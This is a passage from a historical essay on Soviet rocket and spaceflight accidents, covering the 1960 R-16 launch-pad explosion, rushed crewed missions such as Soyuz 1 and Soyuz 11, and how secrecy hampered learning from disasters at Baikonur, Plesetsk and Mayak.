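It is unclear how much the crew slept. Lorenzo von Matterhorn writes that they worked all night, at the end of 72 hours without a break, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, the managers stopped work until morning. Boltenko's account supports a break, at least from the riskiest work, since he writes that the managers postponed replacing the distributor until the 24th.

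The engineers no longer trusted the control panel to burst the right membranes, so they decided to set off the remaining charges by hand, using a separate battery that they carried up the service ladder. This was a sensible response to the previous day's failure, but it meant that people had to be on the missile late in the countdown.

That afternoon the State Commission held its last meeting and heard that defects in the panel's design and manufacture had caused the wrong commands. According to Boltenko, the members then made the fatal decision to have the crew return the control system's stepping switches to zero 30 minutes before launch, to prevent more false commands. They overlooked that by then the crew would have connected the missile's batteries, which was due an hour before launch, and that earlier steps would have removed every lock on the second-stage engine.

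The crucial switch was the sequencer, which sent commands to the missile's systems in a fixed order. After the day's tests, it was still in the position it would have reached after a launch. Turning it back to zero was harmless while the missile had no power, but with the batteries live, the sequencer could send real commands as it moved.

One of those commands opened a valve that controlled ignition of the second-stage engine. The designers had included it as a backup in case the normal ignition command failed in flight. About an hour before the explosion, the crew had burst the second stage's last membranes, so only this valve still kept the propellants out of the combustion chamber.

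In RussianSpaceWeb's version, the reset was less planned. People in the command bunker noticed that the sequencer was in the wrong position only after the batteries were live. Someone may have connected the batteries early out of concern about the cold. Khrushchev's son Sergei quotes a witness in the bunker who heard one man ask whether to move the switch to zero and another tell him to go ahead. Both versions may be partly true, since the bunker crew could have been carrying out the commission's order. But in Boltenko's version the main mistake was made hours earlier, when senior men approved the dangerous sequence, while in RussianSpaceWeb's it was made by an operator correcting an oversight under pressure.

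The investigators' report supports the sequencer explanation, so an older one is probably wrong. Before the report became available, Oberg (1990), in *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, followed the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* in suggesting that a technician had plugged the first stage's cable into the second stage's socket.

People on the pad were doing jobs simultaneously that they should have done one after another. They hurried up and down the service platforms to fix last-minute faults, while Konoplev followed the checks from a bus parked nearby. Spectators were also standing around the missile. By one account, the only draft diagram of the missile's electrical system was missing because the engineer carrying it could not get permission to enter.

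When the second-stage engine fired, it burned through the tanks below it within moments. The fireball was up to 120 meters across. People on the service platforms were trapped above the flames, and some jumped into them. People who ran on the ground reached a fence and a strip of fresh tar that melted under their feet. A survivor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* remembered the road melting in front of people trying to reach cover. Others jumped into pits around the pad and suffocated in the fumes. The explosions lasted about 20 seconds, and the fire burned for two hours.

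### The safeguards and who removed them

Any of the safeguards below could have prevented the accident or greatly reduced the number of deaths.

| Safeguard | What happened | Who removed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing known faults before delivery | The missile reached the range with unsolved problems, including unreliable membranes | Yangel, and the military officers who accepted it |
| Practicing on a model | The crew handled a fueled R-16 for the first time on 23 October | Yangel |
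| Clearing the pad before fueling | About 150 people stayed, and about 250 were there the next evening | Nedelin and Yangel broke the rule, and the range's officers did not enforce it |
| Draining the tanks before repairs | Engineers replaced parts on a fueled missile | Nedelin and the State Commission |
| Keeping the second stage's membranes intact until the control system was ready | The crew burst the last ones about an hour before the explosion, with the sequencer still to reset | The launch managers |
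| Resetting the sequencer before connecting the batteries | The crew connected the batteries first | The State Commission, according to Boltenko |
| A control system that could not start an engine during a reset | The reset opened the ignition valve | Konoplev's bureau |

A better circuit from Konoplev's bureau or a different order for the last steps could have prevented this ignition. But the missile had already shown several other faults in two days, and fixing one would not have made it safe to stand beside. Clearing the pad would have protected people whatever went wrong. The State Commission had a wooden viewing terrace at a ground station 800 meters away, far outside the fireball. Nobody there seems to have been hurt, and two lieutenants from the station led 30 soldiers to the pad as the first rescue party.

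Sending the spectators away would still have left about 100 people working on the missile. To protect them as well, the commission would have had to finish the repairs before fueling, or drain the tanks.

### A chair for the marshal

Gerchik commanded the range, and Lieutenant Colonel R. M. Grigoryants, the head of its second test directorate, was responsible for the R-16 tests. Formally, clearing the pad was their responsibility. But Nedelin commanded the service they belonged to and chaired the State Commission, with Gerchik as one of his deputies, so Gerchik had nobody above Nedelin to appeal to at Tyuratam.

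Shortly before the explosion, Marshal Nedelin was safe at the viewing terrace, where the commission had gathered to watch the launch. When someone announced another 30-minute delay, he demanded a car to the pad to find out what was going on, and many of his subordinates followed. Gerchik did not ask them to leave. He ordered a chair for Nedelin and a couch for the other officials, and Nedelin sat down 15 to 20 meters from the missile.

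Once Nedelin was there, other people had reasons to come. Lieutenant Colonel Evgeny Ostashev was in charge of testing Korolev's R-7 and had nothing to do with the R-16. He came to get Nedelin's signature on paperwork for a new R-7 launch site, and he died on the pad.

According to Chertok's memoirs, General A. I. Sokolov, a member of the State Commission who headed a military research institute, suggested to Nedelin on the morning of the 24th that it might be safer to sit farther away. Nedelin called him a coward, and Sokolov left for Moscow, which probably saved his life. The account is secondhand, but it would explain why a lieutenant colonel like Grigoryants kept quiet.

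Nedelin may have been under pressure himself. Eyewitnesses recalled that he received at least two calls from the Kremlin on 24 October asking when the R-16 would fly, possibly from Khrushchev, though they were unsure who was calling. These accounts rely on memory, but they are plausible because Khrushchev badly wanted the missile. According to Boltenko, Nedelin also reported to him on the preparations every day. But Nedelin and Yangel had encouraged Khrushchev to expect the date he was asking about.

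Nedelin's closest associates defended his trip to the pad as a sign of dedication, while other veterans said he only distracted the crew and made the pad less safe. His decision to sit near the missile suggests that he did not understand the danger. Much of the State Commission seems to have misjudged it too, since at least four of its 18 members died and Gerchik suffered severe burns. In trying to meet the deadline, these men risked their own lives along with the soldiers' because they believed the leaking missile would not explode.

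Some senior engineers were less confident. A few minutes before the explosion, General Mrykin invited Yangel and A. G. Iosifyan, a leading electrical engineer, for a cigarette away from the pad. Iosifyan persuaded a colleague named Bogomolov, who did not smoke, to come along. According to Chertok, Iosifyan and Bogomolov hoped to talk Yangel into delaying the launch again. The break saved all four men. Yangel saw the explosion from outside the launch complex, and his companions had to hold him back from running into the fire.

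### How many died?

The most useful record is a casualty list that Major General G. Efimenko, then acting commander of the range, signed on 27 and 28 October. It names 74 people who died on the pad: 37 officers, 20 sergeants and soldiers, and 17 civilians from industry, six of them from Yangel's bureau. It also counts 49 injured.

| Deaths | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- |
| 54 | Names on the memorial at the mass grave; also the figure the Soviet government gave in 1989 |
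| 74 | People on the official list who died on the pad |
| 78 | The 74, plus four who died later in the hospital, according to a state commission in 1994 |
| 90 | The 74, plus 16 who died of their injuries over the following months, according to RussianSpaceWeb |
| 92 | The 90, plus two soldiers whose bodies searchers found outside the site after the list was complete |
| 126 | Chertok's figure |

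Most of these figures are compatible. When Oberg visited the memorial in 1990, he counted 54 plaques and asked his guide how many other victims had been sent home for burial. The guide guessed about 40. If 92 people died, the number would be 38. RussianSpaceWeb also reports 84 soldiers and officers in the mass grave, but that exceeds its own count of military deaths, so it is probably an error for 54.

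The gap between the death tolls of 78 and 92 comes mainly from the hospital, where one count has four deaths and the other 16. The higher count covers several months, and many of the patients had severe burns or had breathed poisonous fumes. Their treatment also started badly because officials at first refused to tell the local doctors which "secret" chemical had poisoned the patients, and relented only after repeated demands. A total of about 90 therefore seems more likely than 78, though Russia's emergencies ministry still called 78 the official toll in October 2024.

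Chertok's figure of 126 deaths is much harder to reconcile with the list. Even if all 49 of the injured had died, the total, including the two soldiers found later, would be only 125, and at least one of the injured, Gerchik, survived. The figure may have started as a count of everyone killed or injured, though Boltenko repeats it alongside a separate count of more than 50 injured. If 126 is a correct count of deaths, dozens of people must be missing from a list that looks careful and even names privates.

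The evidence for higher figures is even weaker. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150, but more than 60 of the dead have been named. Lorenzo von Matterhorn claims that all but a handful of the 250 people died, but the list of injured contradicts this. In 1965 Western newspapers reported as many as 300 deaths, citing Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had spied for the West. One of those stories, kept as a clipping by the CIA, also wrongly reported that the missile had a nuclear propellant.

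### The investigation

Yangel reported to the Kremlin the same night that there were 100 or more casualties, including several dozen dead, and that a search for Nedelin was under way. Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, with a group of senior officials, and they were at the pad by 9 a.m. the next day. The government announced only that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

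The investigators were insiders. One, Konstantin Rudnev, chaired the state committee responsible for missile production. His deputy, Lev Grishin, had been a deputy chairman of the test commission and was dying of his burns in the hospital.

The investigators identified the cause quickly and were fairly blunt about it. They found that the design of the control system had allowed the ignition valve to open during preparations, a flaw that no earlier test had revealed. They wrote that the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset the sequencer before switching on the missile's power. They also criticized the managers for being too confident in the missile's safety and making decisions without thorough analysis, and noted that far more people had been on the pad than should have been.

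*The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) identifies cultural and political influences as the primary causes. Abiin and colleagues began with that hypothesis and relied on interviews, published accounts and a chronology, so their study is better read as an interpretation than as a test. The investigators' finding of overconfidence does not explain where the confidence came from. Politics explains much of the hurry, but not why Nedelin left the terrace, since he could have asked about the delay by telephone.

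Brezhnev told the staff at Tyuratam that the commission did not intend to punish anyone. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said. This was partly true, because Nedelin, Konoplev and Grigoryants were dead. But Yangel had survived, and he later told Khrushchev that the disaster was all his own fault. He kept his job, though he had a heart attack and missed months of work. Chertok names one man, I. A. Doroshenko, whom the authorities nevertheless held responsible.

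Leniency made some sense, because the surviving engineers knew more about the missile's faults than anyone else and had less reason to hide them if they did not fear prison. But Brezhnev's remark also treated the matter as settled by the deaths, which left open who would have the authority to clear a launch pad the next time a marshal wanted to stay there.

The commission recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the launch sequence, and better safety measures. It also wanted the damaged pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and flight tests resumed in November, which would have left little time to carry out the other recommendations. The next R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961, just over three months after the explosion but five months before the original official date.

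Accounts of that flight conflict. Boltenko calls it a success, Lorenzo von Matterhorn says it failed, and Oberg writes that the 1961 flight tests were generally unsuccessful. They may disagree partly about what counts as success, since a missile can leave the pad safely and still miss its target. The R-16 entered service on 1 November 1961, and by 1965 the Soviet Union had deployed 202.

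## Did the rush cost lives in the piloted space program?

Four Soviet cosmonauts died in flight. Vladimir Komarov was alone aboard Soyuz 1 when it crashed in April 1967, and the three men of Soyuz 11 died when their capsule lost its air on the way home from a space station in June 1971. A trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had died on the ground in an oxygen-chamber fire in 1961. Early spaceflight was dangerous at any pace, so we can blame haste for a death only if engineers left something out to save time and keeping it would have saved the crew.

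The table includes Voskhod 1 and the N1 moon rocket, whose flights killed nobody, because looking only at fatal flights would make every shortcut seem deadly.

| Case | Pressure | Safety step dropped | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voskhod 1, October 1964 | Fly a crew of three before the Americans flew two | Pressure suits and ejection seats | Crew landed safely |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | Two years without a Soviet crew in space, with May Day approaching | A fully successful uncrewed flight | Komarov died |
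| Soyuz 11, June 1971 | Have a crew living on a space station before the Americans did | Pressure suits | All three men died |
| N1, 1969–1972 | Race to the moon | A ground firing of the complete first stage | Four failed launches, no deaths |

### Voskhod 1: three men in a cabin built for one

Vostok, the spacecraft that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961, had a single ejection seat. The seat would throw the cosmonaut clear if the rocket failed early in the launch, and at the end of a normal flight he used it to leave the capsule and land under his own parachute. By the end of 1963 Korolev's bureau knew that NASA was building a two-man craft called Gemini. The bureau's next spacecraft, Soyuz, would not be ready in 1964, so its engineers began fitting three seats into Vostok and called the result Voskhod.

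Konstantin Feoktistov, one of Vostok's main designers, had told Korolev that even two ejection seats would not fit. RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod* describes how Korolev came back to him in February 1964 with an incentive: if Feoktistov found a solution, Korolev would lobby for an engineer to join the crew. Feoktistov took out the ejection seat altogether. Small solid-fuel motors would soften the landing so that the crew could stay inside, but they would have no means of escape at the end of the countdown or in the first 40 to 50 seconds of flight. The cabin had no room for pressure suits either, so even a small air leak would have killed all three, as Zak notes in *World's first space crew flies riskiest mission ever!*

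It is unclear who wanted the three-man flight. Vasily Mishin, then Korolev's deputy, recalled that Khrushchev telephoned Korolev and ordered it, while Khrushchev's son insisted that the idea was Korolev's. Siddiqi thinks that someone in the party or government gave the order but finds the evidence that it was Khrushchev inconclusive. He also quotes the diary of General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training and found Korolev distressed at having to convert the Vostoks in a few months. But RussianSpaceWeb points out that a politician was unlikely to have chosen the number three unless Korolev had told him that three men might fit. Korolev probably helped to start the project and then disliked the timetable.

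The Military-Industrial Commission wanted the crew in orbit by mid-August 1964. They flew on 12 October, six days after an uncrewed test flight, so the engineers missed the deadline but kept one important check. Komarov commanded, and Feoktistov got his seat. They landed safely after a day, five months before the first Gemini crew flew. One safe landing is little evidence that the risk was small, since even with a one-in-five chance of disaster, four out of five such flights would have landed safely.

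Voskhod also took engineers away from Soyuz. Siddiqi argues that it set back the Soviet piloted program by about two years. After the second and last Voskhod crew flew in March 1965, the country had nothing new to launch, and in 1967 officials were anxious to end this gap in flights.

### Soyuz: three tests and three failures

Soyuz could change its orbit and dock with another craft, which cosmonauts might have to do on a moon mission. The plan for its first piloted flight was ambitious. Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, and three men would follow a day later in Soyuz 2. The two craft would then make the first Soviet docking in space, two of the three men would climb across in spacesuits, and both craft would land the next day.

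The second part of Siddiqi's history, which NASA published, covers the uncrewed tests in detail. The first Soyuz, launched in November 1966, lost nearly all the propellant for one set of thrusters within fifteen minutes of reaching orbit. Controllers struggled for two days to bring it down, and its self-destruct charge blew it up when it overshot toward China.

On 14 December the next rocket's engines shut down at ignition, and workers returned to the pad to make it safe. About 27 minutes later, a service frame touched the rocket and tilted it. Gyroscopes sensed the tilt and fired the escape rocket above the spacecraft, which set the fueled Soyuz alight. Most people had time to run, but a Major Korostylev sheltered behind the pad's concrete walls and died. The gyroscopes could fire the escape rocket even with the launcher's power off, a design fault nobody had noticed. Engineers had tested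 the escape system only three days earlier, but with the spacecraft's tanks empty, so they did not learn it could start a fire.

In February 1967 a third Soyuz reached orbit, had trouble with its orientation, and came down on the ice of the Aral Sea. It sank because a badly fitted plug in the heat shield had left a hole 30 millimeters long in the bottom. Soyuz crews would not wear suits during the descent, so the loss of air through the hole would have killed them.

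After the two flights that reached orbit, many members of the State Commission concluded that a cosmonaut could have corrected most of the faults by hand. Kamanin was even pleased by the trouble with the automatic controls, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, because it showed the value of having a pilot. The commission members had a point about steering, as Komarov would soon demonstrate, but a pilot could do nothing about a hole in the hull or a jammed parachute.

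### The decision to fly Komarov

After discussions in February and March 1967, most of the designers recommended that the next flight carry a crew, although the obvious next step was another uncrewed flight. Mishin had led the bureau since Korolev's death in January 1966. According to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Dmitri Ustinov, the party secretary who oversaw the space program, pressed Mishin to launch. The Americans had flown ten Gemini crews since the last Soviet crewed flight. May Day was close, and Brezhnev was about to attend a meeting of communist leaders in Czechoslovakia.

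The pressure is well documented, but the exact deadline is an inference from the launch date. The evidence is firmer for a related project, a flight around the moon. Kamanin recorded Mishin telling doubtful designers that Ustinov and another official had dictated its schedule. In a 1990 interview, Mishin complained that his bureau never worked "without being hurried or pressured from above." Yet he denied that deadlines caused any mistakes on Soyuz 1, saying that no supervisor would have approved a system he was unsure of. Mishin was defending his own engineers, but blaming the Kremlin would have been easier in 1990, so his denial deserves some weight.

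Others in the program wanted to fly too. Mishin's notes show that Komarov himself pressed to move on to piloted flights, and Chertok heard similar impatience from Gagarin, Komarov's backup. Mishin's notes fit badly with a story that Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his medals and rank unless he flew.

At least three people objected to the launch. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief in Mishin's bureau, thought the new heat shield needed more testing. General Mrykin and Anatoly Kirillov, a senior officer at the launch site, were also opposed. The majority outvoted them at various meetings. On 14 April the State Commission heard about at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft and decided to start fueling. Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he was not fully confident of success but had no strong grounds to object. None of the doubters seems to have worried about the parachutes.

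### Why both parachutes failed

Soyuz 1 lifted off early on 23 April. One of its two solar panels failed to open, which left it short of power, and two of its orientation systems malfunctioned. The commission canceled Soyuz 2. After an attempt at automatic descent failed, Komarov lined the craft up by eye against the horizon, used gyroscopes to hold its orientation through the Earth's shadow, and fired the engine on his nineteenth orbit. He performed the maneuver accurately, although he had never trained for it.

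In a normal landing, the craft threw off the lid of its parachute container at an altitude of about 9.5 kilometers. A small braking parachute came out, slowed the craft to about 40 meters a second, and then pulled out the 1,000-square-meter main canopy. Once the main canopy had filled, it released the braking parachute.

The investigators concluded that the container had gripped the main parachute too tightly for the braking parachute to pull it out. Once the lid came off, the pressure inside the container fell to that of the thin air outside, while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. At 9.5 kilometers the difference is about 73 kilopascals, a force of more than seven tonnes on each square meter of wall, and it bent the walls inward.

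A sensor detected that the craft was falling too fast and released the reserve parachute. The reserve tangled with the braking parachute, which was still attached because only a full main canopy could release it. A single fault had therefore disabled both the main and reserve parachutes. The Space Review puts the impact speed at 40 meters a second, or 144 kilometers an hour, the speed expected with the braking parachute alone. The impact killed Komarov, and the landing motors and leftover hydrogen peroxide then burned the wreck.

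RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident* describes another explanation, which Chertok favored. The factory baked each capsule in an oven to harden its heat protection. When Soyuz 1 was baked, its parachute containers were installed without their proper lids, so sticky resin may have got inside and roughened the walls. Feoktistov doubted this because he found no support for it in the production records, and some factory workers angrily denied it. Mishin believed for years that someone had packed the parachute badly.

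If either the pressure or the resin was to blame, Soyuz 2 had the same weakness, and all four cosmonauts might have died if the second launch had gone ahead. The Space Review considers this almost certain. Near certainty fits Chertok's resin theory better than the official pressure theory, because the system had worked in at least four drops from aircraft. If air pressure had jammed the parachute half the time, the chance of four good drops in a row would have been one in sixteen. Those capsules had imitation heat protection and never went into the oven, so the drops could not have revealed a resin problem. Still, two more parachutes failed in tests after the accident, so Soyuz 2 would probably have been in serious trouble on either theory.

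The uncrewed Soyuz flights had not tested the parachutes under the right conditions. One craft blew up before landing, another never left the ground, and the third had a hole that let the pressure equalize. One more uncrewed flight, with an intact capsule, would have had a good chance of exposing the fault. The earlier tests were two to eight weeks apart, so another might have delayed the program by about two months. That delay would have been acceptable from an engineering standpoint, but the program would have missed May Day. The engineers did not know about the parachute problem, but they knew that no Soyuz had yet come home intact. Of the four cases, this is the one where haste most clearly led to a death.

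Haste is seldom the only cause of an accident, however. In *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020) compared Soyuz 1 with seven American mishaps. They found that the nine most frequent problems included poor schedule control, weak risk management, incomplete procedures and inadequate inspection. A slower program with the same inspectors might still have missed a roughened container, but it would have flown the test.

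### The memo and the last words

A much more dramatic version of Komarov's death has circulated widely. Wee (2012) reposts an account from *Starman*, by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, in which American listening posts in Turkey picked up Komarov "crying in rage" at the people who had put him in a botched spaceship. The book also says that Gagarin passed a memo listing 203 faults to a friend in the KGB, and that it never reached Brezhnev. The friend told the story decades later, and no copy of the memo seems to have surfaced.

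The recordings of the flight contradict the story of his rage. The last transmission that ground controllers heard came after the engine had fired. The Space Review quotes Komarov as saying in it, "I feel excellent, everything is in order." He thanked everyone and began to report the separation of the modules before contact broke off. It is unlikely that anyone heard him after that, because the main radio antennas were in the parachute lines and nobody was within range of the other antenna.

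The recordings are incomplete because Komarov also spoke to remote tracking stations. A Soviet tracking official wrote in 1996 that he had heard a West German tape in which Komarov, on one of the last orbits, said the temperature was rising and he was dying. But the cabin was at about 13 °C shortly before the first landing attempt, and Komarov still sounded calm two orbits later.

The 203-fault memo is harder to disprove. However, The Space Review documents 101 anomalies that engineers reported openly to the State Commission, so the leaders did not need a secret memo to know that the craft had problems. The commission still approved the launch, which reflects worse on it than the memo story, in which frightened subordinates kept the truth from the people in charge.

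### Deadlines the program missed

Soviet managers sometimes gave up a launch date because of technical problems. They planned to fly the first Soyuz crew in December 1966 but postponed the flight repeatedly as tests went wrong. They canceled Soyuz 2 within hours after Soyuz 1 first had trouble in orbit.

After the crash, the Soviet Union stopped piloted flights for 18 months. Engineers made the parachute container larger and conical, polished its walls, and added a separate way to release the braking parachute. They also began photographing each step of packing the parachutes. Six uncrewed Soyuz craft flew before the next cosmonaut went up in October 1968, and two crews finally carried out the docking and transfer in January 1969. *Komarov*, an online biography, also puts the delay to the lunar program at 18 months.

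The fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, in November 1967, therefore passed without a piloted flight. It was probably the most important date in the program. The party had wanted two cosmonauts to fly around the moon by then, and in December 1966 the first crew was scheduled to leave the following summer, after four uncrewed flights. According to NASA's history, Mishin planned to launch the crew separately on a Soyuz rocket because the main booster burned toxic propellants and he did not yet trust it. The uncrewed flights kept going wrong, and no cosmonaut ever flew the moon craft, even after an American crew orbited the moon in December 1968, which suggests that deadlines did not simply overrule engineers.

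### Soyuz 11: a valve and a missing suit

On 29 June 1971 Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev left Salyut 1, the first space station. They undocked at 9:28 p.m. and started their descent three orbits later, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*. When explosive charges separated the craft's modules, the shock opened a valve meant to let in fresh air only near the ground. They were more than 150 kilometers up, and the cabin lost its air within about two minutes. The men lost consciousness before they could close the valve. The capsule landed normally, and the recovery team found them dead inside.

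This mission was somewhat rushed. The Soviet Union had built Salyut in little more than a year, well ahead of the American station, Skylab. A few days before the launch, doctors found a spot on one cosmonaut's lung, and managers replaced the whole crew with its backups instead of waiting. But the valve would probably have killed the original crew too. Eight crews had landed safely in Soyuz since the redesign, so one more test flight would almost certainly have gone well. More time would have exposed the flaw in the valve's design only if someone had thought to test it against that particular shock.

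By contrast, everyone knew that the crew had no suits. DavidDarling.info's *Voskhod* compares flying without them to the gamble of 1964. The hole in the uncrewed Soyuz of February 1967 had shown what a leak would do to a crew without suits. Engineers strengthened the heat shield in response, which dealt with that leak but left crews unprotected against any other. The descent module was only 2.2 meters across, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 3* (2018), and three men in suits did not fit. After the deaths, the program flew crews of two in suits, starting in September 1973.

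The remedy meant giving up one of the three seats, and the managers had had four years to adopt it. They were competing with the Americans and wanted larger crews, which helps to explain why they did not. But they had accepted the risk for years, a decision that the safe landing of Voskhod 1 may have made easier, and it is hard to connect that decision to any deadline.

### The N1: testing in flight

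The N1 rocket was supposed to land a cosmonaut on the moon. The version that flew had 30 engines in its first stage, and engineers never fired them all together on the ground. Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, argued for a test stand large enough to do so, but Korolev decided against it because of the time and money it would take. Because each engine could fire only once, the factory could test only samples from each batch.

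This was a serious omission. If each engine had worked 99 times in 100, all thirty would have worked together only about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), even before considering how neighboring engines can disturb one another. The rocket could survive losing a few engines, but engineers needed to see how the others would behave. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed while the first stage was still firing.

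Lack of money explains at least as much of this as haste. Siddiqi writes that Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau, which designed the engines, had little experience with rockets and no test stand for an engine of that size. Of 57 firings of a smaller forerunner in 1962, only eight were completely successful. Mishin recalled that 500 organizations in 26 departments were building the N1, and that only nine of them answered to the Military-Industrial Commission. The rest often ignored orders for parts. Korolev could have built the stand with more money, and a later deadline might have let him wait for it.

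The worst failure came on 3 July 1969, when an N1 rocket fell back seconds after liftoff and destroyed its launch pad. The explosion was far larger than the R-16's, but nobody died, because the rocket carried no crew and the range had cleared the area before launch.

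## How did secrecy and weak accountability affect learning from accidents?

By the time of the N1 launches, the range was clearing the area around a rocket, which it had failed to do for the R-16 in 1960. Soviet launch crews had evidently learned something from that disaster, even though the government had never admitted it happened.

People could learn from accidents in secret, but secrecy kept warnings from people in danger and findings from engineers elsewhere. It also left almost nobody outside the programs who could press for changes.

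### People who were not warned

Villagers along the Techa went on using the river for years because nobody had told them about the radiation. In August 1960, a man on his way to help with a harvest north of Chelyabinsk saw a few posters at a bridge over the Techa that prohibited drinking the water because it was polluted. As he remembered them, the posters did not mention radiation. It is unclear when they went up, but Mayak had made its worst discharges nine or ten years before he saw them. His account is in a 1961 CIA report, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduced in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

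After the 1957 explosion at Mayak, people farther from the site saw bluish-violet colors in the sky, and the regional press speculated that they were polar lights. According to Rabl, officials never explained why they were ordering farmers to slaughter their livestock and leave their villages, though everybody could guess that something had gone wrong at the plant.

Another CIA informant said that every food shop closed in Kamensk-Uralsky, a town in the path of the cloud, and that trains and trucks brought in new supplies two days later. People queued as they had in the worst wartime shortages. They were angry that a few leading citizens wore small radiation counters that nobody else could get. This account is hearsay, but it suggests that residents knew about the danger and had no way to tell which food was safe.

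After the R-16 explosion, officials at first refused to tell the hospital which propellant had poisoned its patients. The range was already closed to outsiders, so telling a few doctors would have revealed little. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the authorities also advised the families of the dead to say their relatives had died in a plane crash.

### Bondarenko and the oxygen fires

On 23 March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, at 24 the youngest of the first cosmonaut trainees, was finishing a ten-day isolation exercise in a pressure chamber. He took off his medical sensors, cleaned his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton wool, and threw it away without looking. It landed on an electric hot plate and caught fire. The chamber's air was rich in oxygen, so the flames spread at once to his suit. The doctor on duty could not open the hatch until he had equalized the pressure, which took several minutes. Bondarenko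 died of his burns that day.

*Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) reports that the Soviet public first read about Bondarenko in *Izvestia* in April 1986. Three American astronauts had also died in an oxygen fire, during a ground test of Apollo 1 in January 1967. Like Bondarenko's chamber, their cabin contained materials that burned fiercely in oxygen, had a hatch that nobody could open quickly, and lacked effective firefighting equipment. Oberg argues that knowing about Bondarenko's death might have been enough to prevent the American fire.

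It is doubtful that Soviet openness about accidents would have prevented the Apollo 1 fire. According to Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, NASA could already have learned from at least seven oxygen-related fires at American test facilities. Three had broken out during uncrewed tests of Apollo's life-support systems, and another had killed two Navy divers in 1965. Four days after the Apollo 1 fire, another oxygen fire killed two Air Force technicians. NASA was also slow to learn from Soviet accidents that it did know about. The Soyuz 11 crew died in 1971 because they had no pressure suits, but NASA did not make such suits standard on the space shuttle until after it lost Challenger in 1986.

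A better example of the harm is the first spacewalk, in 1965. Alexei Leonov had serious trouble moving around outside Voskhod 2 and nearly died, but Soviet statements described the walk as effortless. Few people had experienced the danger, and Oberg writes that the misleading statements led NASA to underestimate the difficulty. In mid-1966 NASA nearly lost an astronaut who ran into the same problems.

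Secrecy also made true reports harder to recognize. By 1973 Oberg had collected about a dozen stories of cosmonauts who had supposedly died or been hurt on secret missions, and he concluded that the reports of deaths in flight were all baseless. Meanwhile, Soviet editors were airbrushing real trainees out of group photographs. Some of these trainees had only been expelled, but a Western researcher could easily mistake their removal for an attempt to hide a death.

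### More fires at the launch sites

The R-16 explosion did lead to reforms at Baikonur. The range formed a new military fire brigade in December 1960, according to Russia's emergencies ministry, and began strictly controlling what everyone near a rocket did on launch day.

On 23 October 1963, a crew spilled kerosene while fueling an R-9A training missile in its silo. According to the ministry's account, the oxygen in the silo had risen to one and a half times the permitted level. The next day, as the crew changed the bulb in a lamp that had gone out by the telemetry room, a spark ignited the kerosene vapor, and eight people died. The fire came three years to the day after the R-16 explosion, and Baikonur has not launched rockets on 24 October since.

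The new rules may have kept the death toll down by limiting how many people were in the silo. But the crew were still working around a propellant spill, much as the R-16's crew had worked around a leak. Secrecy is hard to blame for this, because people at Baikonur knew about the R-16. They had learned to keep crowds away from rockets, but they had not learned to stop work until a spill was made safe.

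Remembering an earlier accident did not always help either. In December 1966, after the engines of an uncrewed Soyuz rocket shut down at ignition, the bureau's deputy for testing, Arkady Ostashev, proposed draining the spacecraft's hydrogen peroxide on the pad. His brother Evgeny had died in the 1960 R-16 explosion. RussianSpaceWeb reports that two senior colleagues wanted to leave the propellant aboard to save time. The argument was almost the same as the one before the R-16 explosion. The escape rocket set the spacecraft on fire about half an hour after the shutdown, so the crew probably could not have finished draining it in time.

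A closed inquiry failed most clearly at Plesetsk, a military launch site in northern Russia. On 18 March 1980, a Vostok-2M rocket exploded during fueling with dozens of technicians on the pad. Fifty people died, 45 of them instantly. The official investigation essentially blamed the ground crew for breaking fire safety rules. On 23 June 1981, another crew narrowly avoided a similar explosion, and a new investigation traced the cause to a valve whose materials could start an explosive reaction on contact with hydrogen peroxide, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Facilities of Plesetsk Cosmodrome*.

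For fifteen months, crews presumably kept fueling rockets with the same kind of valve, while the official lesson was to be more careful. People who knew the program doubted the first verdict but had no public way to challenge it. An open inquiry might also have got it wrong, since the explosion had killed many of the witnesses and destroyed much of the evidence, but the families of the fifty dead men would have had a strong reason to keep asking what had caused it.

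Foreign reporters learned of the 1980 explosion only in September 1989, when they visited Plesetsk and saw a memorial in the town's main square, the Deseret News reported. Another nine men had died there in June 1973, after a leaking rocket's countdown stopped automatically 15 seconds before liftoff and the launch managers sent two crews to make the rocket safe. The authorities had not announced either accident.

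### How the 1957 explosion became known

Garbled reports of the Mayak explosion reached the West within months. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper described a "catastrophic accident" and connected it with Soviet nuclear weapons tests. In 1959 an Austrian paper reported an accident at an atomic plant, and a 1962 review of nuclear incidents listed an unconfirmed reactor accident, but none of the three identified a waste tank as the source.

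Zhores Medvedev, who was living in exile in Britain, mentioned the explosion in the *New Scientist* of 4 November 1976. His article, *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), was about how Soviet scientists had begun to think independently of the party. In it, he wrote that buried waste had erupted like a volcano.

When experts doubted him, Medvedev looked for evidence in published Soviet scientific papers. He reasoned that ecologists would have used such a large contaminated area for research, and that censors would have removed place names but left in references to plants and animals. A review of his later book, which the CIA kept on file, describes how he compared these papers with ordinary studies of radiation in nature, identified omissions and distortions, and worked out the extent of the accident.

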